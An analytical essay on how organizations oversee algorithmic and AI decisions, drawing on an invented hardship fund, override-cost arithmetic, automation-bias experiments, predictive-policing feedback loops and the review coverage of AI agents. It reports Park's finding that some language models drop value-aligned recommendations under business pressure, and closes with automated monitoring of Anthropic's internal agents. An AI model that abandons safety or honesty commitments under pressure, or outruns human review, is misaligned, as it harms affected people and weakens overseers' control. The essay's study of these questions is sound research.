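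Ji concedes that teachers, families, institutions and markets inevitably shape what people aspire to. But Ji claims that AI differs because of "algorithmic compression", which turns many loose, revisable influences into a single fast path that looks settled before the person has had time to test it. Ji's opening case makes this plausible for private life. A security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems spent months talking to a chatbot, which praised his work and promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It also gave him a place to meet the agent, but nobody came.

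The argument is weaker for organizations. An office that applies an income ceiling never had a loose mixture of influences for an algorithm to compress. Neither of Ji's two opening cases (the other is a student choosing computer science) involves an organization deciding on someone's application, and Ji presents no data comparing AI with human procedures.

So the reply refutes any claim that categories fixed in advance show that a system is in charge. But some of these categories are harder to challenge than others. An applicant can argue that losing a job counts as "sudden need", but he can't dispute a cost prediction he has never heard of. Several officers with paper files would probably misjudge different people, while a single score is wrong about the same kind of person every month. On the other hand, a formula may be easier to inspect and correct than an experienced officer's habits.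 Much depends on whether anyone can revise the category, and whether they ever do.

### How far a model's recommendations can move

When the recommendation comes from a commercial language model, the organization may be unable to change part of the criterion, because the vendor's training limits what prompts can achieve. To test this limit, Park measured how often a model reverses its recommendation under pressure. Each of the 20 scenarios offers two options. Option A serves an ordinary business aim, and option B fits the vendors' published values (safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, autonomy and the welfare of third parties). In one scenario, contamination in a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the options are to continue production and monitor the levels (A) or to halt production and find the source (B). Park ran each scenario 50 times with a neutral prompt and 50 times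 under each of three kinds of pressure (shareholders demanding cuts, a looming bankruptcy, and competitors who had already chosen A), which gave 4,000 answers per model. Park counted a reversal when a model favoured B under the neutral prompt but chose it less than half the time under pressure.

| Park's results | Llama before the vendor's training | Llama after it | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
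| Scenarios favouring B under the neutral prompt | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Reversals in those scenarios | 20 of 30 (67%) | 5 of 57 (9%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 1 of 60 (2%) |
| Average share of B answers, neutral → under pressure | 58% → 43% | 92% → 82% | 100% → 74% | 100% → 98% |

GPT and Claude differed a lot under identical prompts. In a scenario about subscriptions that renew automatically, GPT always recommended making renewal opt-in under the neutral prompt, but did so in at most 3 of 50 runs under each kind of pressure. Claude never changed its answer in that scenario. Neither model reversed in the scenarios about physical safety and honesty. An organization that chooses between these models is therefore also choosing which recommendations it can easily get, perhaps without knowing it.

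The bottom row of the table is a reason for some caution in comparing the two Llamas. Pressure moved the untrained model by 15 percentage points and the trained one by 10, which is not a huge difference. The untrained model reversed much more often largely because it started so close to 50%. Park says that training both creates the preference for B and makes it hard to reverse, but these averages support the first claim better than the second.

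Another limit is that the models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not suggest a compromise or ask for more information. The option that fitted the vendor's values was always B, so a habit of answering "B" would look like a commitment to those values. Such a habit can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT switched almost entirely to A in some scenarios. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 are small models, and larger or newer ones may behave differently.

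The pressures were also fairly weak reasons for a model to change its choice. For example, shareholders' desire for higher profits is a poor reason to leave contamination uninvestigated. Park never gave a model the organization's written policy or a new fact that made A the better choice, so the experiment is not enough to conclude that "prompting harder" cannot help.

In a second study, the two Llamas ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions, 50 times each. The untrained model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings, and the trained one in 28%. Customers' share of first places rose from 8% to 42%. The rankings were only slightly more balanced after the vendor's training, with their average distance from equal weights falling from 0.316 to 0.300, where 0 means perfect equality. Neither version was neutral, and an organization that had not run such a test would not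 know which priorities it was getting.

Still, a manager who has her own reasons for choosing A can ignore a model that always recommends B. The model's rigidity determines the decision only if she can't choose anything it hasn't recommended, or if she has stopped looking for alternatives. Park suggests, without testing the idea, that organizations may even prefer to hand their most contested decisions to a model, because one that rules out some options spares them an internal argument.

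### Who can change the menu, and who does

To judge who controls the options and the criterion, one can ask who can add an option, recover a screened-out case or change the score, and whether anyone does. Suppose the rules of the invented fund allow all of this. The officer may pay a different amount by writing to the finance team, she may open any removed application, and the trustees may redefine the score. Over a year she changes the amount forty times but opens no removed applications, and the trustees have not discussed the score since they bought the software. She then has real control over how much people get, but the system controls who gets considered, and the score still uses the supplier's definition of need.

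A record of no changes can be misleading, though. If the officer had read fifty removed files chosen at random and found that every one deserved its refusal, she too would have recovered nobody. The fund would then have good reason to leave the screening alone, and it would have made that decision itself. So the fund needs to record how often someone checks the removed files, as well as how often someone changes the result.

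## Recommendation and sign-off

The officer in the invented hardship fund now has the full file, a box where she can type any amount, and a button for refusing the system's recommendation. She can therefore override the system, meaning depart from its recommendation, in every case that reaches her. She may still sign nearly all the recommendations, partly because overriding burdens her in a way that signing doesn't, and partly because seeing a recommendation changes what she believes about the case.

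### When an override is worth the trouble

A reviewer who looks only at her own costs will override a recommendation only if

$$p \cdot L > c$$

- $p$ is the chance, as she sees it, that the recommendation is wrong.
- $L$ is her own loss if she lets a wrong recommendation pass.
- $c$ is what an override costs her over and above signing.

She therefore overrides when $p$ is higher than $c/L$. Suppose one wrong payment in four in the imaginary fund is discovered, and each discovery leads to four hours of letters and meetings for the officer. Then $L$ is a quarter of 240 minutes, or 60 minutes. If an override takes 6 minutes longer than a signature, her threshold is 6/60, or 10%.

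$L$ can be very different from the harm an error does. The fund loses £900 on every wrong payment, whether or not anyone notices. An applicant the fund wrongly refuses may lose his home, but if such people rarely complain, the officer's $L$ for a wrong refusal is close to zero and she has little personal reason to question it.

Office procedures mostly affect $c$. In the table's hypothetical month, the officer gives 170 of the 200 recommendations a 2% chance of being wrong, 20 a 12% chance, 8 a 30% chance and 2 an 80% chance. If she is right about these chances, about ten of the 200 are wrong.

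| Illustration, $L$ = 60 minutes | $c$ | Threshold | Overrides | Wrong recommendations signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 4-minute form to sign, a 10-minute form to override | 6 min | 10% | 30 | about 3 |
| One click to sign, the same form to override | 10 min | 17% | 10 | about 6 |
| The same, plus a 20-minute written justification for overriding | 30 min | 50% | 2 | about 8 |
| The same, plus a 40-minute meeting because she has used up her quota of overrides | 70 min | 117% | 0 | about 10 |

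One-click acceptance raises the threshold without making it any harder to refuse, because the threshold depends only on how much more time refusing takes than accepting. In the bottom row, the officer would sign a recommendation that she knew was wrong, since letting it pass takes 60 minutes of her time and stopping it takes 70. A daily target for finished files has a milder effect. If it makes a minute today worth two minutes later, when the complaints arrive, $c$ in the top row doubles and the threshold rises to 20%.

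The fund could restore the balance by asking for written justifications for approvals as well. That would bring $c$ back to 10 minutes, but the officer would spend about 67 hours a month writing them.

A low threshold is not always better, though. In the top row, about 24 of the officer's 30 overrides stop a payment that was perfectly sound. If $K$ is her loss from overriding a sound recommendation, she should override only if

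$$p > \frac{c + K}{L + K}$$

The threshold is 55% when $K$ equals $L$ and $c$ is 6 minutes. It rises to 78% if $K$ is three times $L$ because her managers forgive anyone who followed the system and blame anyone who departed from it.

The rule so far assumes that she has already formed a view of the case, but she has to read the file to do that. Suppose she expects 5% of recommendations to be wrong, and that a two-minute look at the file would always reveal the errors. Looking saves her $L - c$ whenever it reveals an error, so it is worthwhile if $0.05 \times (L - c)$ is more than 2 minutes. The expected saving is 2.7 minutes when $c$ is 6 minutes, so she looks, but only 1.5 minutes when $c$ is 30 minutes, so she doesn't. The demand for justifications therefore does more damage than the table shows, because she now misses even the errors that would have been obvious to her once she looked.

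### Who has to explain

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, distinguish two roles that any kind of AI system can have in a workflow, based on whether people must justify overriding it. The system is an *assistant* if the organization treats evaluating and overriding its output as part of a professional's job. It is a *manager* if the organization expects people to follow its output and requires them to justify departing from it.

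They interviewed 16 workers in the United States. The six doctors among them used systems that flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses, and checking those suggestions was part of the job. A recruiting director described the other arrangement, in which his team usually adopted the system's recommendation. Once it had appeared, he said, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." His $c$ included an argument with his colleagues, even without a written procedure requiring one.

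Lee and colleagues also describe an *arbiter*, a system that makes the decision and leaves a worker to explain it. The bankers in their sample told customers about loan refusals that they had not made and often could not explain. Two of them recalled bankruptcies that followed medical bills or natural disasters, where they thought the system had overlooked what mattered but had little means of correcting it. The threshold is irrelevant here because the worker has no way to override the decision.

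An algorithm can be a manager in this sense without staff always following it. Two crew members at restaurant chains worked under automated scheduling, and somebody came in to check that staff followed it. One of them said they complied for a while after each visit, then went back to doing what they preferred. The system had the organization's backing but little real authority between visits.

Sixteen interviews can show that these arrangements exist, but not how common they are. The interviewees in each role came mainly from one industry, so some of the differences between roles may be due to differences between medicine and banking. Lee and colleagues asked people about overriding the algorithm but didn't count how often they did it.

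The UK Home Office has a tool with the features of a manager. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends cases to officials for immigration decisions or enforcement. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training manuals for it under freedom of information law, and The Guardian reported on them in November 2024. According to the manuals, officials who reject a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons, while those who accept it click a button and confirm that other records are up to date. The Home Office has said that the tool is rules-based and that a person is responsible for each decision.

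There are good reasons to make officials explain why they reject a recommendation, since the explanations could help the Home Office correct the tool and could expose an official who treats people arbitrarily. But the same reasons apply when officials accept a recommendation, and the manuals don't require an explanation then. The manuals describe the screen's design, so they can't show how many wrong recommendations officials accepted because of it.

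In an antitrust complaint of August 2024, the US Justice Department made similar allegations about RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. It alleged that property managers had to justify declining a recommended rent, and that RealPage's pricing advisers reviewed their reasons. It also alleged that RealPage pressed clients to switch on "auto-accept", which adopts recommended rents within set limits. With auto-accept on, a recommended rent within those limits takes effect unless somebody steps in, so a manager has to notice it before she can refuse it.

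RealPage denied wrongdoing. In November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement, without a trial on the allegations. Its main terms restrict the use of competitors' recent non-public data and require changes to features that held back price cuts. The department was concerned that competing landlords might end up charging coordinated rents. The case is useful here for its description of how accepting a recommendation can become the easy choice, though that description remains an allegation.

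### How advice changes the estimate of error

The burden of overriding a system cannot explain every failure to do so. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. Braking takes almost no effort. These people presumably believed the car would stop, so their $p$ was too low. Psychologists call this tendency to rely on automated output too much and check it too little automation bias.

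Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied one consequence of it in five experiments with 3,132 online participants. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

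In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6%. A replication used prerecorded answers in case technical failures had affected the result, and the rates were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied the stakes. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing.

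| Marcoccia and colleagues' results | Declined, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, no stakes | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Experiment 2, stakes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Experiment 3, no stakes | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Experiment 3, stakes, with a reminder at every question | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Experiment 4, advice appears unasked, no stakes | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
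| Experiment 4, advice appears unasked, stakes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Participants became more confident as their accuracy fell. In experiment 2, without stakes, they rated their confidence at an average of 29.6 out of 100 when they worked alone and 75.9 when they could consult the AI.

The rows without stakes are weaker evidence than they look, because a person who loses nothing by being wrong may as well give any answer they have. The rows with stakes are stronger evidence, because there answering pays only if one is more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 2, people with both AI and stakes were right on 17% of questions and declined 2%, for an average loss of about 6 cents a question. People without AI lost about 1 cent, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

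Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would do less to make people decline questions when AI was available, but the data did not support this. In experiment 3, stakes raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI advice still responded to the stakes, but their baseline rate of declining was much lower.

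The participants' mistake was also understandable. They did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and if their everyday experience of AI was good, they had some reason to expect good answers. GPT-5.5 and two other recent models frequently answered the film questions correctly, apart from the hardest one. If an adviser is right nine times in ten, declining 2% of the questions would be reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the advice is usually correct.

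An experiment that mixes good and bad advice is closer to office conditions. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a tempting wrong answer and take some thought to solve correctly. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, and to explain each answer briefly.

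The first of three experiments tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those who had it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on only about half the puzzles, but followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

The 79.8% probably overstates the effect of the advice. People chose when to ask, and may have asked mostly when they were stuck. The chatbot's wrong answers were also ones that many people reach by themselves, so some participants would have given them without help. Bad advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and this estimate avoids both problems because chance determined who had the chatbot and when it was wrong.

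The average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, slightly more than people managed alone, so a chatbot that was wrong about half the time did no overall harm on these puzzles. But whether a participant solved a puzzle now depended heavily on the chatbot's answer, with a difference of almost 40 percentage points between good and bad advice. This is a shift in real authority, and it would have been one even if the chatbot had always been right.

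In the third experiment, some participants received a bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed good advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

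Shaw and Nave always combined the bonus with feedback, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, small stakes without feedback improved accuracy only modestly. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but feedback may well account for much of the effect Shaw and Nave found. It is also the part that offices find hardest to supply. The officer in the invented fund might take six months to learn about a wrong payment and might never learn about a wrong refusal.

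### Overriding the wrong recommendations

If a reviewer's suspicions have little to do with where the errors are, making it easier to override will produce more overrides but not better decisions. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found signs of this problem. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test, using short personal profiles. For each prediction, the students chose between a recommendation from a statistical model and one from another person. The researchers matched the two recommendations to be almost identical and told the students that both were typically off by 15 to 20 percentiles.

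Some students had to accept the recommendation they chose, and they picked the algorithm 66% of the time. Others could adjust it afterwards, which raised the algorithm's share by 7 percentage points. These students were less likely to adjust a recommendation if it came from the algorithm. They were also less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to change them by less when they did.

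Sele and Chugunova conclude that putting a person in the loop increased the use of recommendations but made the final decisions less accurate. In their summary on Oxford Law Blogs, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, they note that the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant for the algorithm's recommendations alone. The failure to catch large errors is more worrying, since catching them is the main reason to have a reviewer.

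The students had only a short profile, so they had little chance of recognizing a large error. An officer with bank statements and a telephone is better placed. Still, the experiment illustrates a danger that Green (2022) found in government policy. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveyed 41 policy documents and argued that they require oversight that, according to most of the research, people cannot reliably perform. The requirement then makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the option to correct an algorithm made people more willing to use it, although they corrected it badly.

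It can help to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the algorithm's recommendation. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, which they saw either before or after making their own judgment. Wrong support did more harm when it came first. A reviewer who has already written down her view can notice that the recommendation differs from it, instead of having to come up with a different view after reading the recommendation.

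These studies, like the experiments with AI summaries, did not test trained staff on their own cases, so the percentages are a poor guide to what happens in an office. But it seems likely that wrong advice can also make trained staff less accurate than they would have been alone, and that they may feel more confident despite this.

A study summarized in University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) found that people also make less use of good advice than they could, so automation bias can't be added to every decision as a constant. A doctor in Lee and colleagues' sample wanted the system to tell him when its performance might be limited, for example because a scan did not resemble the ones it had learned from. Such a warning would help with both problems by raising $p$ in the cases where it ought to be higher and leaving it unchanged in the rest.

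### Volume and lost practice

Sign-off can weaken over the years even if the rules stay the same. If the officer in the imaginary fund has 140 working hours a month for 300 files, she can spend 28 minutes on each. If better software lets the fund shortlist 1,500, she has less than 6 minutes for each. She can still refuse any file, but her review is a much weaker check on each one.

Software companies already face this problem because AI can write code faster than people can read it. According to a column in The Straits Times, Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The column also cites an eight-month study at an American technology company, in which higher productivity came with "cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making". A senior engineer who approves changes all day may therefore be a weaker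 safeguard than the rule is meant to provide.

Shaw and Nave tested a mild form of such pressure by giving some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. In that experiment, the time limit mainly made people worse at the puzzles and had no reliable effect on how often they followed wrong advice after asking for it. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, people under time pressure rejected wrong advice and then found the right answer only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than without the pressure. Hurried people can still sense that the advice is wrong, but have no time to work out the right answer.

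Reviewing too little can also make later reviews harder. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) describes how software teams that accept AI output with little scrutiny lose their shared understanding of their product. It calls the accumulated loss "cognitive debt", by analogy with the shortcuts in code that programmers call technical debt. An engineer who no longer knows how the product works needs longer to judge the next change, so she has more reason to skip reviewing it. This argument proposes a mechanism without measuring it, and a team may also take on such debt deliberately to deliver sooner.

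The best-known measurement of lost skill is a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

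A fall of 6 percentage points matters to patients, but the study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused it. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to almost 1,400 between the two periods, and that tired or hurried doctors also miss growths. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, but it might be long enough to lose a habit of searching if the doctors had come to expect a coloured box around anything suspicious. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to use the AI or work without it, and then tested all of them unaided, would provide much better evidence.

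Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills. An office could similarly have its staff decide some cases without seeing the recommendation, though this would slow the work and might lead to some extra mistakes.

An organization may instead try to keep its reviewers alert by holding them responsible for errors. This raises $L$ in the rule, so reviewers with enough time and skill will read more carefully, but those who lack either will just take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the impact when the larger system fails, like the front of a car in a crash.

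### If the system is usually right

One could argue that the officer who signs everything is doing the right thing. If the system is more accurate than she is, she will make more mistakes by trusting herself. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be optimal, and they are right about the arithmetic.

Suppose that each case in the invented fund has one right answer, pay or refuse, that the system finds it 95% of the time and the officer 85%, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 185 times, and the system will be right in about 142 of those and the officer in about 43. If she overrides the system whenever she disagrees, she reduces the fund's accuracy from 95% to 85%. Even when she feels sure, her disagreement alone gives only a 23% chance that the system is wrong.

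She can do better if she knows why she disagrees. Suppose that in 30 of her 43 good disagreements she can point to information the system never had, such as a phone call in which the applicant mentioned losing his job. If she overrides only in those 30 cases, the fund's accuracy rises to 98%. She then signs 970 of the 1,000 recommendations, and a careless colleague might sign just as many.

Krass (2025), introducing two working papers by the economist Alex Moehring and others, raises the possibility that people and AI systems working together often achieve no measurable gain. That would be unsurprising if reviewers mostly lack this kind of extra information or use it badly. In such cases, the organization might reasonably drop the review.

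The objection is therefore a good defence of the officer's conduct, but it doesn't establish that she is deciding. In the 970 cases, a different recommendation would usually have led to a different payment, even though she had good reasons to defer. Similarly, a patient who follows a surgeon's advice because the surgeon knows more is usually wise to do so, but has still handed over most of the real authority.

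The argument also holds only if someone has shown that the system is more accurate by the right standard (in the invented fund, sudden need rather than future cost). The officer can't establish this herself, because she sees one file at a time and rarely learns how a case turned out.

The fund's trustees could settle whether the officer should defer to the system by testing both. Suppose an independent panel decides 500 old applications from the full files, and the system agrees with the panel more often than the officer does. The trustees could then instruct her to follow the system unless she knows a relevant fact that it lacked. The system would control most individual decisions, but the trustees would have given it that control through their authority over the rules, and could take it back if a later test went badly. If nobody has run such a test, an officer who defers to the system because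 she thinks it is more accurate is relying on an untested assumption.

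## Allocating resources and carrying out actions

The trustees of the invented hardship fund can test the system on old applications only if the fund has evidence about them, and a system that allocates resources can influence which evidence the fund collects. Suppose the fund can afford 100 home visits a month to check for false claims, and the system sends most of the visitors to the district where earlier visits found the most. More visits find more false claims, so next month's figures seem to justify sending the visitors back. The officer has little evidence about the other district because hardly anyone went there, even though nobody has hidden anything.

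### Patrols and records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Residents report some of the recorded incidents and patrolling officers discover others, so the records depend partly on where patrols go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out how extreme the resulting feedback loop can become.

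The simplest version of their model has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The officer finds crime at the true rate and records it honestly, so any distortion comes only from the feedback between patrols and records.

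The effect is easier to see without chance. Suppose a department divides 1,000 patrols a month between the two districts in proportion to the previous month's discovered incidents. Crime is equally common in both, and one in ten patrols in each finds an incident. If A starts with 60% of the recorded incidents, it gets 600 patrols, which find 60 incidents, while the 400 patrols in B find 40. The split therefore stays at 600 to 400 every month. The software's forecast that 60% of incidents will be in A always matches the records, so an audit comparing the two would find nothing wrong.

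Chance also affects the urn's result. Ensign and colleagues show that if the crime rates are equal, the long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the number of balls of each colour at the start. If the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, B has about a one in four chance of ending up with more than half of the patrols, despite having fewer records. Whoever chose the starting records has more influence on the result than the true crime rates do.

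A small difference in crime makes the problem worse. In the table, patrols find crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, and the department starts by dividing patrols equally between the two.

| Illustration | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Incidents found in A | Incidents found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| Month 2 | 476 | 524 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Month 3 | 452 | 548 | 45.2 | 60.2 |
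| Month 4 | 429 | 571 | 42.9 | 62.8 |
| Month 12 | 260 | 740 | 26.0 | 81.4 |
| Month 25 | 92 | 908 | 9.2 | 99.9 |

Ensign and colleagues' goal is for each district's share of the patrols to match its share of the crime, which for B is 11/21, or 52.4%. (One could prefer another goal, such as more patrols where crime is more serious, but the department would need to know the true rates for that too.) The department gets B's share of patrols exactly right in month 2, because the equal patrols of month 1 allowed a fair comparison. It then counts the same difference again. The incidents found in month 2 reflect both B's higher crime rate and the extra patrols already there, but the department attributes the whole difference to crime. As a result, the ratio of B's patrols to A's is multiplied by 1.1 every month.

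Ensign and colleagues prove that in their urn, too, the patrols eventually all go to B, though this can take a very long time. The department in the table ignores records older than a month. If it kept all its records, and chance played no part, B would need about 2,000 times as many records as it started with before it received two-thirds of the patrols. Ignoring old records helps the software respond to real changes in crime, but it also speeds up the loop.

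Reports from residents hold the loop back because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. If the software uses both kinds of incident, A's share of the patrols settles at

$$x^* = \frac{1+\kappa}{2} - \sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2 - \lambda^*\kappa}$$

- $\lambda^*$ is A's true share of the crime.
- $\kappa$ is the total weight of reported incidents in the two districts, divided by the weighted difference between their rates of discovered incidents.

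With equal weights for reported and discovered incidents, the districts in the table have $\lambda^* = 10/21$ and $\kappa = 21$. A then gets 46.4% of the patrols and B gets 53.6%, only slightly more than its proper share of 52.4%.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with data from Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had used in an earlier study. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, and based on estimates of drug use, the true daily rates were 3.69 and 2.82. The first area should therefore have received 56.7% of the patrols. When the simulation used only discovered incidents, it sent every patrol there. When discovered and reported incidents are weighted equally, the formula gives the area about 60%. That error is fairly modest, but the result depends on residents reporting crime at the true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues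 point to considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

### Correcting the records

If nine patrols in ten go to district A, they will discover nine times as many incidents there as the remaining patrols discover in district B, even when crime is equally common in both. Ensign and colleagues therefore propose discarding 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B before entering the rest into the software. Under their general rule, the department discards each discovered incident with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols.

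In the earlier example with equal crime rates, the department finds 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. It discards 60% of the incidents from A and 40% of those from B, which leaves 24 in each, so it divides the next month's patrols equally. In month 2 of the table, it would keep about 24.9 incidents from A and 27.4 from B, and B's share would stay at 52.4%. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they have interviewed too many people from one group, but they give each of that group's answers less weight instead of discarding some.

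The correction only filters the records, so a police department can use it without access to the software's code. This matters for rule-level authority because a department that bought its software could fix the problem without the supplier's help.

Ensign and colleagues tried the filter on Lum and Isaac's version of PredPol, a commercial product. In 300 simulated runs of one year each, the unfiltered program's allocations varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the right shares. With the filter, they still varied a lot, but around the right shares. The simulations used estimated drug use, so they don't show how much PredPol distorted patrols in any real city. The filter also assumes that a patrol finds crime at the true rate wherever it goes. If officers in one district search more people per patrol, the filter will count the extra findings as extra crime.

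The filter also can't help a district that gets no patrols, because it has no incidents from there to keep. The 700 applicants whom the imaginary fund's system removes are in the same position. Ensign and colleagues give the example of hiring, where an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. Similarly, the fund learns what a grant achieved only if it pays one. To learn about the applicants the system removed, it would have to use some of its visits, or even some of its grants, for people chosen at random from the 700.

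A police commander who signs the monthly patrol plan may have plenty of time to check it against the records and may be free to change it, and the officers on the street still decide whom to stop. But the plan helped produce those records, so she is unlikely to find a reason in them to change it.

### More actions than anyone can check

The commander can approve an allocation plan before the patrols go out, but a system that carries out actions may leave no point at which a person can approve them. If each action waits for a person's approval, the system can act only as fast as people can check. Otherwise, people become supervisors who review some of the actions afterwards. An organization can move from approving every action to reviewing some of them simply by letting the system do more.

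The share of actions that people can look at is the review coverage:

$$\text{review coverage} = \frac{\text{number of actions people can check}}{\text{number of actions the system takes}}$$

Suppose the invented fund lets its system request documents, update records, send letters, pay grants and issue refusals. The system takes 5,000 actions a month. The officer has 140 hours a month for checks. If each takes 7 minutes, she can check 1,200 actions, or 24%. If the number of actions doubles, she can check only 12%, though she works just as hard and has the same right to reverse anything she sees.

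One obvious response is to shorten the checks, and organizations feel pressure to do this when review limits how fast they can work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint inside Anthropic as its model Claude produced more code. The company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the principle that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. Suppose a programming job takes eight hours of writing and two of review. If a machine makes the writing ten times faster, the job takes 2.8 hours, of which review is now 71%. Even instant writing would make the whole job only five times faster, and any further gain would have to come from spending less time on review.

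The amount of work done by AI agents can rise quickly. These are systems that carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as a code editor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June 2026 agents still did less than people. A researcher who spent all day reviewing would have to check the agents' work about three times as fast as they did it, and reviewing is only part of her job.

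However, low coverage is not always a problem, because which actions people check matters at least as much as how many they check. Of the 5,000 actions in the fund example, 200 are payments, 800 are refusals, and the rest are mostly routine steps such as reminders. Checking the 1,000 payments and refusals takes the officer about 117 hours. She could approve every one of them before it took effect and use her remaining time to sample the other 4,000 actions. Her overall coverage would still be 24%, but no applicant would get a result she hadn't looked at. She would have a quarter of the 28 minutes she once had for each file, so she might miss more.

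### A veto that comes too late

Timing matters too. Suppose the system in the invented fund acts immediately, and the officer can undo an action only within two working days. With 20 working days in the month, the system takes 250 actions a day and she checks 60.

If she works through them in order, 190 actions are still waiting at the end of the first day. That is more than three days' work, so she reaches the second day's actions too late to undo them, and the delay grows from then on. She still checks 1,200 actions a month and has the right under the fund's rules to reverse each of them, but she can no longer use that right.

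If she instead checks 60 of each day's actions on the same day and never looks at the rest, she can undo any error she finds. Her coverage is 24% either way. The share of the system's wrong actions that she actually stops is roughly

$$\text{coverage} \times \text{share of errors she notices} \times \text{share she can still undo}$$

If she notices 80% of the errors in what she checks, she stops about 19% of all wrong actions when she samples each day's work. When she works in order, the last factor soon falls to zero and so does the whole product. (The formula assumes that the errors she sees are as common as the ones she doesn't. If she can guess which actions are risky, she will do better.)

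Few actions have such a clear deadline. The fund in the example can ask for a £900 grant back, but the recipient may have already spent it on rent. It can overturn a refusal on appeal, but the applicant may have lost his home by then. Actions can also build on each other. If the system refuses an application, closes the file and tells the housing office that the case is over, reversing the refusal does not by itself reopen the file or correct what the housing office was told.

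An organization can protect the officer's veto by delaying actions. It might hold every payment for a day, or let the system draft refusals but not send them. But a day's delay can also harm people in sudden need. It therefore makes sense to require prior approval only for actions that are hard to undo, and to let the system carry out reversible ones immediately. Someone must then decide which actions are hard to undo, and if that decision is left to the system, it also controls when the officer gets a say.

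Another option is to have software check the software. Anthropic disclosed how it does this in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the figures for August, when about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examines all their actions before they take effect, usually within seconds. That month it analysed more than 1 billion decisions and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000.

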